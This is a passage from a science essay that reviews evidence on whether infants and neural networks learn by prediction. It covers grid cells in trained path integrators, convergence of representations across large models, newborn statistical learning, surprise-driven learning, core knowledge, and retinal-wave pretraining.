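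Edge detectors probably form because finding edges makes almost any visual task easier, so their presence in a baby or a network is very weak evidence that it learned by predicting. In animals, neural activity that starts before the eyes open may also help form these detectors.

More complicated features can also form without prediction. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) describes an 11-layer network whose oriented edge filters were fixed in advance, so it doesn't test how edge detectors arise. Each layer learned to compress the output of its filters by keeping the directions in which natural images vary most, without labels or an overall error signal. Early layers responded to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and shapes. People were asked to tell which group of pictures matched the preference of a unit in the last layer. They were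 right 87 per cent of the time for a network trained on 10,000 images, 68 per cent for an untrained network, and 96 per cent for one trained with labels on the full ImageNet collection of over a million images.

### Grid cells

Edges are so common in pictures that it is unsurprising when different learners come to detect them. A stranger feature, such as the firing pattern of grid cells, would be a better test. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Each one fires whenever the animal stands at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. The cells fall into a handful of groups called modules. Cells in one module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

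Grid cells help with path integration, which means keeping track of your position by adding up your own movements, as you do when crossing a dark room. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why shifted copies of the same lattice suit this task. If a cell is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever in the room the animal is. In experiments, disrupting grid cells makes animals worse at path integration.

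In 2018 two groups reported patterns like those of the brain's grid cells in artificial networks that had learned to track position from velocity. The networks seemed to have converged on the brain's very odd solution, though one group's grids were often square, and critics compared the other's to smoothed noise. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, then gave a mathematical account of why hexagonal grids should appear when the units, like real neurons, cannot have negative activity.

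In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on the task, varying the architecture, the settings and the way position was reported. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres across. Few had even one unit with a convincing grid, although the search had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

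Whether the networks developed grids depended mostly on the form of their output. Networks that reported coordinates developed none, and neither did those whose output units each had a simple bump of activity around one place. Grids appeared only when a dip in activity surrounded each bump, and only for particular shapes of dip. Real place cells, the hippocampal neurons these outputs stand for, do not show such a dip.

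The dip matters because it gives the target a preferred spacing. In one dimension, the strength of a wave of frequency k in such a target is

f(k) = α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k² / 2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k² / 2)

where α and σ are the height and width of the bump (E) and of the dip (I). If the bump has height 1 and width 1, and the dip has height 0.5 and width 2, the strongest wave repeats about every 6.5 units. Without the dip, the strongest "wave" has frequency zero, so it never repeats. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers had in effect put the grid into the training target. In their networks the spacing of the grid followed the width of the bump, which the programmer chooses, and almost every network had a single module. When they gave the output units mixed sizes and several bumps each, as real place cells have, the networks tracked position just as well and the grids vanished.

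Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grids appear exactly where their theory predicts. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, repeated that networks almost never develop grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to the task. A second reply from Schaeffer's group, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

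As far as I the theory goes, the two sides mostly agree that the target has to have a certain shape.

Sorscher's group thinks this confirms the theory, while Schaeffer's group thinks it shows that path integration alone does not produce grid cells.

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington see the unrealistic dip as a serious problem, but they do not think sensitivity to settings is fatal, since the brain could simply use the settings that work. They conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they must track position, encode it well and keep their activity low and non-negative. Getting several modules also takes an objective that stops rewarding the network for separating places it can already tell apart. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that derive several modules this way, and one is their own. Other details still matter a lot. In *A simple model of co-emergence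 of grid and place fields* (2026), periodic patterns appeared from every random start, but one change to the design cut the number of grid cells from 58 to 3.

Two learners with the same features may still compute differently. In standard recurrent networks with grid cells, units that fire in stripes across the floor seem to track position, and the network can do this without the grid cells. In the brain, according to the best-supported account, grid cells track position together with partner cells that also respond to the direction of movement. Dorrell and Whittington call this difference an open puzzle.

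Nearly all the successful networks represent position. Schaeffer and colleagues expect that, in general, learners that solve a task will tend to agree on the abstract quantities it requires, but much less on how single units encode them. On that view, two babies who can keep track of a ball behind a sofa both represent where it is, but their cells need not do so in the same way.

### Whether large models are becoming alike

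In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on one shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or something else. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. A vision network turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each picture-caption pair, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision network and the ten most similar captions according to the language model. The score is the average share of pairs that appear on both lists, so 1 means identical neighbours, and chance gives about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher.

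Results were already more mixed by 2025. Koepke and colleagues cite work from that year in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data share, and was weaker for networks that had learned only from three-dimensional shapes. In their own test, they enlarged the collection from which the neighbours are drawn. With 1,024 items, a vision network and a language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car, but in a large one, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

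Pairs of language models, or of vision networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall isn't inevitable. Agreement between pictures and text also stayed steady when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, to 1 per cent of it. Text and vision networks therefore agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Recent language models did not continue the upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge either.

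Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined how much agreement between networks arises by chance. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items give higher scores to networks that represent each item with a longer list of numbers, even when the numbers are random. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so larger networks, which have more layers, score higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, then repeated the entire analysis to find the score due to chance. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured similarity by shared neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

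Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree largely because they measure different things. Two networks can agree on which items are neighbours and still disagree on how far apart they are. They also found that the correction for picking the best layer can itself remove a trend. For one family of models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, whereas comparing fixed middle or final layers kept the direction of the trend. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges "remains open". They attribute at least part of the fall in agreement in larger collections to the finer scale of the comparison, which is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' view that only the coarse structure agrees.

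Agreement can also come from the learners' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. Among trained models, agreement was strongest on the hard problems where their reasoning failed. Transformers trained on overlapping internet text share a design and some of their data, so their similarity is weaker evidence about the world than it looks.

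### A predictive learner compared with the brain

A more direct comparison puts a network that learns by predicting next to recordings from brains. Mohammadi, Halvagal and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding neural circuit principles for representation learning through joint-embedding predictive architectures*, describe a model called recurrent predictive learning. Like V-JEPA, it predicts its own description z of a later video frame. It also has an integrator, a part with a memory that combines the descriptions so far into a summary c. The predictor f works from this summary, and the loss is

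L = ‖f(c at time t) − z at time t + Δ‖²

Corrections flow only through the predicting side, which prevents collapse.

The model trained on about 5.7 hours of video in which cartoon animals drift, turn and bounce inside a square. Simple readouts could then recover the animal's identity, position, speed and orientation nearly as well as they could from a network trained with the answers. After seeing eight frames, the model could run on its own predictions for another 16 steps and stay close to the true path. When the researchers changed only the objective, so that the predictor had to match its own later output, the network still learned the animal's identity and position but largely lost its speed and orientation.

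The comparison with visual cortex uses an earlier experiment in which people repeatedly saw four items, A, B, C and D, appear one after another in different places. Later, when only one item appeared, brain scans showed activity in the primary visual cortex where the following items would have been, but not at the places of the earlier items. Thirty-five copies of the model, trained on a similar sequence, did the same, with weaker activity for items further ahead. The model also developed signals like those in the prefrontal cortex of macaques, which track an item's place in a sequence and whether the sequence breaks the usual pattern.

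Mohammadi and colleagues matched the pattern of the recordings but did not try to fit them quantitatively. Their model lacks the feedback connections found throughout the cortex. It also learns by backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradients for gradient descent, which brains probably cannot carry out directly. This second problem is less serious because a version with six stacked circuits, each learning only from its own prediction error, did about as well. In an assessment published with the paper, the journal eLife judged the idea valuable but the evidence incomplete, particularly on whether the method captures both what an object is and how it moves.

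### The order of learning

There is less evidence about the order of learning. Birds would make a good test, because their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 300 million years ago and their brains have no cortex layered like ours. Some accounts hold that crows reach the milestones of object permanence in a similar order to human babies. Psychologists usually test this with a series of tasks based on Jean Piaget's stages, in which the animal or child must find a partly covered object, then a fully covered one, then one moved in plain sight from one cover to another, and finally one moved while hidden.

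Pollok, Prior and Güntürkün tested whether magpies, members of the crow family, could find hidden objects in 2000. The birds could find fully hidden objects by the age at which they start to recover stored food, but the results for objects that moved while hidden were ambiguous. Human infants develop these abilities in roughly the same order, but this order is almost inevitable, since an animal that cannot find a covered object is unlikely to find one that moves between covers. Unlike many babies near the end of their first year, the magpies did not keep searching under the first cover after watching the object go under the second.

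## What infants predict, and what is present at birth

Magpies and human babies go through roughly the same stages in learning to find hidden objects, but this does not show how either of them learns. Pope and Turner's account is right only if babies form predictions, learn from their errors, and start without specific knowledge of the world. An animal can make predictions that it did not learn from errors. A foal walks on the day it is born, so in some sense it expects the ground to hold it, but it has had almost no time to learn this from mistakes.

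### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Speakers rarely pause between words, so people who hear an unfamiliar language often can't tell where one word stops and the next starts. Babies have this problem with every language. *Statistical learning* (Aslin and Saffran, 2025) reports that fluent speech reaches them at three or four syllables a second and that parents seldom say a word by itself.

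One possible clue is the transitional probability, which measures how reliably one syllable follows another:

P(Y after X) = (how often XY occurs) / (how often X occurs)

In "pretty baby", "ty" follows "pre" more reliably than "ba" follows "ty", because many different words can follow "pretty". Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants could find words from this clue alone.

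A speech synthesiser repeated four made-up words of three syllables, such as "bidaku" and "golabu", in random order. It produced 180 words in two minutes, in a flat female voice without pauses or stresses. Inside a word, each syllable always led to the same next one, so the transitional probability was 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the probability fell to about 0.33, and this drop was the only sign of a word boundary.

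After these two minutes, 24 eight-month-olds heard three-syllable strings one at a time, each repeated for as long as the infant kept looking towards a blinking light, up to 15 seconds. They listened to the made-up words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the same syllables in new orders for 8.85 seconds. Infants often attend longer to something new, so the difference suggests that these infants recognized the familiar orders.

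Another 24 infants had a harder test. They heard part-words, which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two syllables of another. These strings had occurred in the stream wherever the two words came together, but the infants still listened to them for longer than to the words (7.60 seconds against 6.77). The differences in both tests were under a second, but differences that large would turn up less than once in 25 attempts if the infants had learned nothing.

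Part-words were also rarer than words (about 15 occurrences each, compared with about 45), so the infants might have told them apart by familiarity alone. Aslin, Saffran and Newport (1998) controlled for this in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* by making two of the four words twice as common as the others. Part-words that spanned the boundary between the two common words then came up as often as the rare words, and infants still told them apart.

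A listener who knows nothing about the stream has to guess among 12 syllables, which gives a predictive loss of 2.48 nats per syllable. A listener who knows the transitional probabilities has a loss of zero on the second and third syllables of each word and 1.10 nats on the first, an average of 0.37. But listening times don't show that the infants predicted anything. An infant could store the syllables as they came and recognise a familiar string afterwards, without expecting "ku" while hearing "bida".

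Younger babies do much the same. *Statistical language learning in neonates revealed by event-related brain potentials* reports that two groups of 15 newborns, nearly all between half a day and two days old, could pick out word-like units from a stream of syllables. In *Sleeping neonates track transitional probabilities in speech*, Fló, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of sleeping newborns who heard a similar stream, with four syllables a second and therefore 1.33 three-syllable words a second. Brain activity followed only the rhythm of the syllables when they were in random order, but when they formed words, it also followed the rhythm of the words after about two minutes, although nothing in the sound marked that rhythm.

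*Statistical learning beyond words in human neonates* (2025), by the same group, used six syllables spoken by six voices. For 34 newborns aged one to four days, certain syllables always came in pairs while the voice changed at random. For 33 others, certain voices came in pairs and said random syllables. Brain activity followed the pairs in both conditions. The order of voices doesn't help in finding words, so the newborns seem to have picked up whatever regularity was there. Rats, dogs and chicks also track transitional probabilities.

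To succeed, the newborns had to separate the syllable from the voice that spoke it. If their brains had treated each of the 36 combinations of voice and syllable as a separate sound, the transitional probabilities would have alternated between 1/6 and 1/12, a difference probably too small to learn from in a few minutes. The ability to separate them could be innate or come from experience. Hearing works before birth, and in the last weeks of pregnancy a fetus learns its mother's voice and some of the melody of her language. Only the pairs of syllables produced an additional brain response, which Fló and colleagues think may be an early form of the adult response to words.

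### Responses to a light that does not come

Researchers can test for prediction more directly by leading a baby to expect something and then leaving it out. Any response in the relevant part of the brain must then come from something other than the missing input.

*Predictive brain signals mediate association between shared reading and expressive vocabulary* describes an experiment by Lauren Emberson and colleagues in which six-month-olds learned that certain sounds came before certain pictures. When a picture did not appear after its sound, the infants' visual cortex responded anyway, but only if the two had reliably come together before. Emberson's group measured this with near-infrared light, which passes through the skull and shows changes in blood oxygen. Infants born prematurely did not show the response six months after their due date.

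Results from electrodes on the scalp are less clear. *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience* reviews another experiment with six-month-olds, in which the picture was missing 20 per cent of the time. The electrodes detected no response when the picture was missing, but the response to the next picture was larger than usual. The infants had noticed the omission, but they may not have predicted the picture.

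Xiao, Robertson and Emberson (2025), in *Evidence of Top‐Down Sensory Prediction in Neonates Within 2 Days of Birth*, used the light-based method on 16 newborns between 11 and 56 hours old. While the babies slept in the arms of a parent or grandmother, they heard a woman say "ba" and then a white light shone on their closed eyes, 108 times in about seven minutes. In some later blocks they heard "ba" six times without the light. Blood oxygen over the visual cortex still rose, by an average of nearly one standard deviation. Another 16 newborns heard the same sound without having learned to connect it with the light, and their visual cortex did not respond to it.

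In matching blocks with six sounds and six lights, the first group showed no reliable response. In Nagai's formula, e = s − ŝ, a light that arrives as predicted gives an error near zero, and a missing light gives an error as large as the prediction. An error signal would therefore be larger when the light is missing. But the babies did respond in longer blocks with 18 lights, which they could predict just as well. Xiao and colleagues suggest that six flashes may have been too weak to measure, or that predictions from other parts of the brain affect the visual cortex only when the input is missing. With 16 babies in each group, the experiment needs replication before it can count as strong evidence.

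Many experiments use a simpler method, playing a rare sound among repeated ones. The rare sound produces a larger brain response, which researchers often interpret as a prediction error. But the larger response may only reflect adaptation, which doesn't require the brain to expect anything. Neurons respond less to a sound they have just responded to, so a rare sound can produce a larger response by activating neurons that haven't responded recently.

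Experimenters can design studies that avoid this problem. The same review describes three-month-olds who heard tones in groups of four. When most groups ended with a different tone (AAAB), the occasional AAAA was unexpected, even though its last tone was a repetition. Adaptation alone should make the response to that tone small, but the infants' brains registered a mismatch.

Using a sound to announce a picture also avoids adaptation, since the sound can't tire the neurons that respond to the picture. Kouider and colleagues (2015), in *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, did this with 28 twelve-month-olds. Expected pictures produced stronger early activity, and unexpected ones produced a surprise response only later. The researchers link this late response to conscious perception. The results are evidence that infants predict, but a prediction error computed by the visual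 cortex itself would probably appear earlier than this surprise response.

Omissions are not a perfect control either, because cells in the retina can respond when a regular series of flashes stops. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (Taylor, Zenke and colleagues, 2026) trained a model retina on films of natural scenes to predict about a tenth of a second ahead, and the model reproduced this response. So when the only cue is a regular rhythm, a response to a missing flash can start in the eye rather than in the cortex. The retina can't explain the newborns' result, because their cue for the light was a sound.

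These results make it likely that infants learn within minutes to predict one event from another, perhaps from their first days. The evidence that their sensory cortex signals prediction errors is much weaker. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* distinguishes predictive processing in general from predictive coding, the specific hypothesis that predictions travel down through the cortex and errors travel up. The infant measurements can't separate the two signals, because when an expected light doesn't appear, the error is exactly as large as the prediction.

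Adaptation also resembles prediction. A neuron that responds less to repetition behaves much like a unit that signals errors in the prediction that nothing will change, which is the first useful prediction in Pope and Turner's account. But adaptation in the visual cortex can't connect a voice saying "ba" with a light.

### Whether errors make infants learn

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, tested 110 eleven-month-olds. Some saw an object seem to pass through a solid wall, while others saw nearly the same event, except that the wall stopped the object. They then taught the infants something new about the object, such as the sound it made. Only the infants who had seen the impossible event learned it.

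The surprised infants also preferred the strange object to a new toy when they could play with either. They tried out the property that had surprised them. Smithsonian Magazine reported that infants banged a toy car that had seemed to go through a wall, and picked up and dropped one that had seemed to roll over a gap without falling.

This differs from gradient descent, which changes only the connections that produced the wrong prediction. A baby who learned only by gradient descent would become slightly more likely to expect toys to pass through walls. But these infants learned better about the sound. The surprise seems to have acted like a temporary increase in the learning rate for anything to do with that object.

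It may have done this simply by making the infants pay attention. *Does surprise enhance infant memory?* notes that surprising events go with longer looking, wider pupils and changes in brain activity, any of which could come with better memory. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation of expectation paradigm*, describe surprise as leading infants to revise their working model of the world. The distinction matters for Pope and Turner's purposes because a better memory for the toy's sound doesn't show that the infants revised their beliefs about walls.

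The sleeping newborns may have learned from errors without looking or exploring. After the stream of made-up words, Fló's group played them three-syllable strings in isolation. Their brains responded differently when the first syllable was wrong, but not when a later one was, so they had remembered only the beginnings of the words. Fló and colleagues suggest that surprise may have made the first syllable memorable, since it is the only one in each word that a listener can't predict. Beginnings are also often easier to remember, which could explain the result instead.

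Stahl and Feigenson (2017), in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children*, extended the finding to older children, who learned a new word for an object only if it had just turned up in an impossible place. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe an experiment by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds watched somebody draw balls, apparently at random, from two boxes that each held many colours. All the balls drawn from one box were the same colour, which is very unlikely, and the infants later spent more time reaching into that box. *Surprise-Induced Learning*, from Feigenson's own Lab for Child Development, lists follow-ups up to a 2025 study of violated social expectations. An exact replication of the first experiment by a separate group would be stronger evidence than another extension.

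### Hidden objects and core knowledge

The infants in Stahl and Feigenson's experiment already expected walls to stop toys. It is less clear where they got this expectation.

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, holds that infants start with a few systems of core knowledge, each for one kind of thing, such as objects, places, numbers or people. The object system assumes that objects hold together, move along unbroken paths and do not pass through each other. Spelke argues that babies could hardly learn these principles by watching objects, because they need the principles to tell where one object ends and another begins. Byrnes thinks that the cortex learns from scratch. A possible reply to Spelke from his side is that points on one object usually move together, so a learner that only predicts the next picture can lower its loss by using one circuit to predict them all.

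In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. Once the infants had grown bored, the experimenters put a box behind the screen. The screen then either stopped when it reached the hidden box or swung through the whole half circle, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible full swing, even though they had already grown bored of that movement. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its way, this difference disappeared.

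Critics replied that infants might prefer the longer swing for reasons unrelated to the box. Decades later, according to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, developmental psychologists still disagree about whether visual differences alone can explain longer looking, since a possible and an impossible event always look different in some way. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend looking time as a measure, partly because infants then learn and explore in ways that fit the violation they saw. This is a good defense of the results with eleven-month-olds, whose banging and dropping would be hard to explain by a preference for certain movements. It gives less support to the results at five months.

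If the 1985 result is right, it rules out Piaget's view that infants have to build up the idea of hidden objects through their own actions, because they do not search for fully covered objects until later in their first year. They could still have learned it by watching. At the rate Byrnes uses for a three-month-old, a five-month-old has been awake for nearly seven million seconds, and objects have been passing in front of other objects for most of that time.

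Later work by Baillargeon's group found gaps in infants' expectations that fit a mixture of the two views. Susan Hespos and Baillargeon reported in 2001 that infants of four and a half months noticed something wrong when a tall object disappeared completely behind a short container. When the same object disappeared inside the container, infants did not notice until about seven and a half months. Baillargeon proposes that infants start with a general expectation that objects persist, then learn which details matter for each kind of event. A learner with no starting expectation might show the same gap if babies see objects pass behind things more often than they see people lower objects into things.

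Researchers can raise chicks without letting them see objects, which they cannot do with human babies. In a 2011 study, Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara reared newly hatched chicks alone with a small object, which the chicks came to treat as a companion. The chicks practised following it when it disappeared behind one of two identical screens. When they then had to choose between two screens of different heights, widths or slants, they consistently chose the only one that could have hidden the object. It made no difference whether they had been able to touch the object before. So chicks do not need months of experience to work out what a screen can hide. However, these chicks had watched the object disappear during practice, and chicks, unlike human babies, can walk soon after hatching.

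Other experiments show that what chicks see affects what they learn. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood reported in 2018 that chicks raised with a virtual object that moved smoothly learned to recognise it from new angles, while chicks raised with an object that changed in jumps did this less well. A learner that predicts the next picture from the previous one would have the same difficulty, because smooth movement makes the next picture predictable.

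Even researchers who emphasise learning think it needs some built-in limits. Aslin and Saffran point out that a stream of syllables contains an unlimited number of statistics, such as how often one syllable comes five places after another, and infants can't check them all. They think evolution and the infant's earlier learning narrow the search. The 1996 paper suggested that some of what looks like innate knowledge may come from innately biased learning.

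### Categories at two months

Researchers can use brain scans to look for knowledge that babies cannot yet show in their behaviour. O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned 130 awake babies at about two months, and 65 at nine months. After removing scans with too much movement or too few pictures, they compared 101 two-month-olds and 44 nine-month-olds with 17 adults.

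The babies saw three pictures from each of 12 categories: cats, crabs, birds, squirrels, rubber ducks, dishes, fences, food, supermarket shelves, shopping carts, towels and trees. The pictures grew larger on the screen to hold the babies' attention. For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were, averaged over many babies. If two different cats produce more similar patterns than a cat and a fence do, the brain region carries information about the category.

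At two months the underside of the visual cortex, which helps adults recognise objects, already carried this information. The result held after the researchers controlled for the size, colour, length and compactness of what each picture showed. Activity there also separated animals from lifeless things. Its correlation with a model containing only this division was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. The rubber duck was grouped with the animals at every age. Activity in a region on the side of the brain, an earlier stage of object processing, did not distinguish categories at two or nine months, so the cortex does not simply mature from simple features to complex ones.

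The scans show the division into animals, small things and large things at two months, though it doesn't appear in where infants look until about ten months. This rules out the idea that such categories form only once infants can handle objects or understand words for them. At two months, the broad division and the 12 categories were about equally strong in the babies' brains, whereas the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied learned broad distinctions before narrow ones. The babies may have passed through a broad stage earlier, or there may not have been one.

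The scans don't show whether the babies had learned these categories. By Byrnes's count, a baby of this age has been awake for about three million seconds. Few babies will have seen a crab or a squirrel, but a learner could still group a new animal with others that have a similar outline or texture. O'Doherty and colleagues compared the babies with an artificial network before and after training. The trained network matched the babies' brains better, whether or not its training pictures were labelled. This shows that a learner can get similar features from pictures alone, but not that babies did. O'Doherty and colleagues doubt that experience explains everything, because two-month-olds see fine detail and colour poorly. They suggest that evolution may have provided a rough ability to separate categories, which learning then sharpens.

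Scans of babies in their first days could help but would not settle the matter, because the visual system gets some of its training before birth.

### Training before the eyes open

Before a young animal's eyes open, its retina produces its own activity. Neighbouring cells fire together, and the activity spreads across the retina in waves. These waves help the visual system set up its connections, for example so that neighbouring points in an image map to neighbouring places in the brain.

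In mice, retinal waves in the second week after birth travel mostly from the side nearer the ear to the side nearer the nose. This resembles the movement a mouse will see when it runs forward. When researchers blocked this preferred direction, cells further along in the visual system became less selective for the direction of movement.

In *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2025) tested whether simulated retinal waves would help an artificial network learn to see. The network had to predict the next frame of a film from the previous ten. Some copies trained first on the simulated waves and then on an animated film of a corridor as a running mouse would see it. Other copies trained only on the corridor film.

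The networks that had practised on waves made better predictions of the corridor before they had seen any of it, and they learned faster at first. They lost this advantage when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer after the practice, so the advantage came from the weights learned for specific connections. The result also held for films from a camera on a cat's head, which include sudden turns and unexpected objects.

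The lead disappeared by the end of full training, when all the networks predicted the corridor about equally well. When practice on waves replaced part of the training on film, keeping the total amount the same, the network was also ahead only for a while. TUM's *How artificial intelligence can learn from mice* (2025), a press release from the university where the group works, describes the pretrained networks as faster and more accurate without mentioning that the lead was temporary. Such a lead could still help an animal that has to avoid predators soon after its eyes open.

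The forward direction of the waves did not seem to matter much. Networks first trained on waves without a preferred direction also learned faster, and moving squares worked about as well as waves. May and colleagues conclude that a clear moving front of any shape helps the network. Earlier, Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* that training a network on retinal waves, either simulated or recorded from real retinas, helped it recognise objects that had moved to another part of the picture.

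Retinal waves fall between core knowledge and learning from scratch. The genome only has to build a retina that produces waves, because a general learning rule can then use the waves to set which cell connects to which. Albert, Schnabel and Field called this "innate learning" in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns* (2008). Behpour, Field and Albert point out in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* (2021) that the animal can then use the same learning rule before and after its eyes open. This also fits Byrnes's argument that the genome is too small to list the connections.

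So finding edge detectors or a sense of direction in a newborn animal shows neither that its genes specify them nor that it learned them from the outside world. The waves alone probably can't explain the categories at two months, since they contain moving fronts but no cats or fences.

### The first observation

Retinal waves are also relevant to an objection to predictive processing. Ward, Rutar and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Adult Mind* that the theory describes adults who already have a history of observations. In its current form, the theory holds that people perceive something by comparing it with expectations from earlier experience. Someone without earlier experience would have no expectations, and so could never make a first observation.

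They propose that infants start with vague predictions that contain little detail and change very quickly. A common way to write the combination of an expectation with a new observation shows how this could work:

estimate = (p × expected + q × observed) / (p + q)

Here p and q are the precisions of the expectation and the sensation, and they set how much weight each gets. Suppose a baby has her first bath in water at 37 degrees, and her starting expectation is 20. If the expectation is very vague, with p = 0.01 and q = 1, her estimate is 36.8 degrees, almost exactly what she feels. If she held it firmly, with p = 10 and the same q, her estimate would be 21.5. When the starting expectation is vague enough, its value hardly affects the estimate.

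This deals with the first value but not with what the values are about. The formula assumes that the baby already has something like a scale for temperature. Ward and colleagues add a set of operations, which they call structure learning, that change the model itself and let it grow into the layered models adults have. They don't claim that existing versions of predictive processing already explain this well for infants.

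The objection is weaker against Pope and Turner's version, because even a random first guess produces an error to learn from. But the designers of an artificial network decide in advance how many units it has and how they connect, and in a baby the genes would have to do this. So Pope and Turner's version still needs structure at the start, in how the baby's brain can change rather than in what she expects.

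### Helplessness as pretraining

If babies learn so much by watching and listening, that might explain why they can do so little else. A foal or a chick walks on its first day, while most children take about a year. The usual explanation is that human babies have to be born early, while the brain is still immature, because human heads are large and an upright posture keeps the mother's pelvis narrow.

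Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, argue that the human brain is relatively mature at birth. They draw on a comparison of 271 events in brain development, such as the birth of neurons and the growth of long connections, across 18 species of mammal. The events come in much the same order in every species, so researchers can put them on a common scale and see where birth falls. Humans are born relatively late on this scale. By then the main connections are largely in place, and scans of newborns show networks that resemble those of adults, but the ability to move develops late.

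Cusack and colleagues think that the helpless months serve the same purpose as pretraining in machine learning. Engineers first train a large network by self-supervised learning, without a particular task in mind. The result, called a foundation model, can then learn many tasks with relatively little extra training. The researchers propose that babies also build up general representations first and connect them to words and actions later. Babies know very few words before eight months, so they can't learn much from labels, and they can do too little to learn much from the results of their larger movements. But they take in a great deal through their senses. The researchers estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds or so and hears a million words a month.

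The evidence cited for movement comes from experiments with simulated bodies. A network trained only to walk has to start again to learn to run, while one that first learns by watching, without acting, can then adapt to many tasks. This shows that a long period without much action can help in principle, but it is weaker evidence about babies, who kick, grasp and move their eyes from the start. In Pope and Turner's story, a baby learns about her own arm by moving it, and these small movements would be part of her pretraining.

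Macaques are helpless for a much shorter time than humans, but their visual representations look quite similar, which is also a problem for the theory. Cusack and colleagues acknowledge this and predict that species with a longer helpless period will have extra features, useful for skills that only they have. Children may also walk late because walking on two legs is hard and their brains are still growing a lot, in which case helplessness would give them time to learn without having evolved for that purpose. The 2026 scans, on which Cusack also worked, fit early learning well. But if categories are partly in place by two months, vision alone seems a poor explanation for ten more months of helplessness.

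The theory is about why babies are helpless, and it could be wrong even if babies learn mainly by prediction. It predicts that towards the end of the first year, babies shift from finding patterns in the input to learning names and actions. Cusack and colleagues suggest testing this by scanning the same infants repeatedly and comparing the changes in their representations with those in networks that learn with and without labels.

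Cusack and colleagues estimate that babies need tens of thousands of times less data and energy than foundation models. This may be because babies start with better biases, choose better what to look at, or have a better learning rule. To narrow down the explanation, researchers can train a network on a child's visual experience, recorded by a camera that the child wore.

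## Predictors trained on recordings of children's lives

A network trained on such recordings takes the place of the baby in Pope and Turner's story. Its weights start out random and the researchers know exactly how it learns, so anything it learns about objects or words must come from the child's recorded experience or from the network's design. These studies test whether learning to predict a child's experience is enough to produce the abilities children have.

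When a model trained on recordings of children's lives succeeds, this shows that the input is sufficient for at least one learner. This matters because some theorists have argued that what children see and hear is too noisy to teach them what they know. But it doesn't show that children learn in the same way. A failure is harder to interpret, since a different learner might have learned from the same recordings.

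Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, describes such a simulation as an environment (the input), a learner (the network and its learning rule) and an outcome (a comparison with real children or with a known right answer). Any of these can weaken the conclusion, because the input may be cleaner than in a real home, the learner may need something no child has, or the test may measure something other than the ability in question.

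### Filling in the next frame

For years, networks trained on children's video did much worse than the same networks trained on tidy collections of photographs, perhaps because a child's camera jerks and blurs, and because a child sees the same few rooms every day. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) got better results by changing what the network had to predict.

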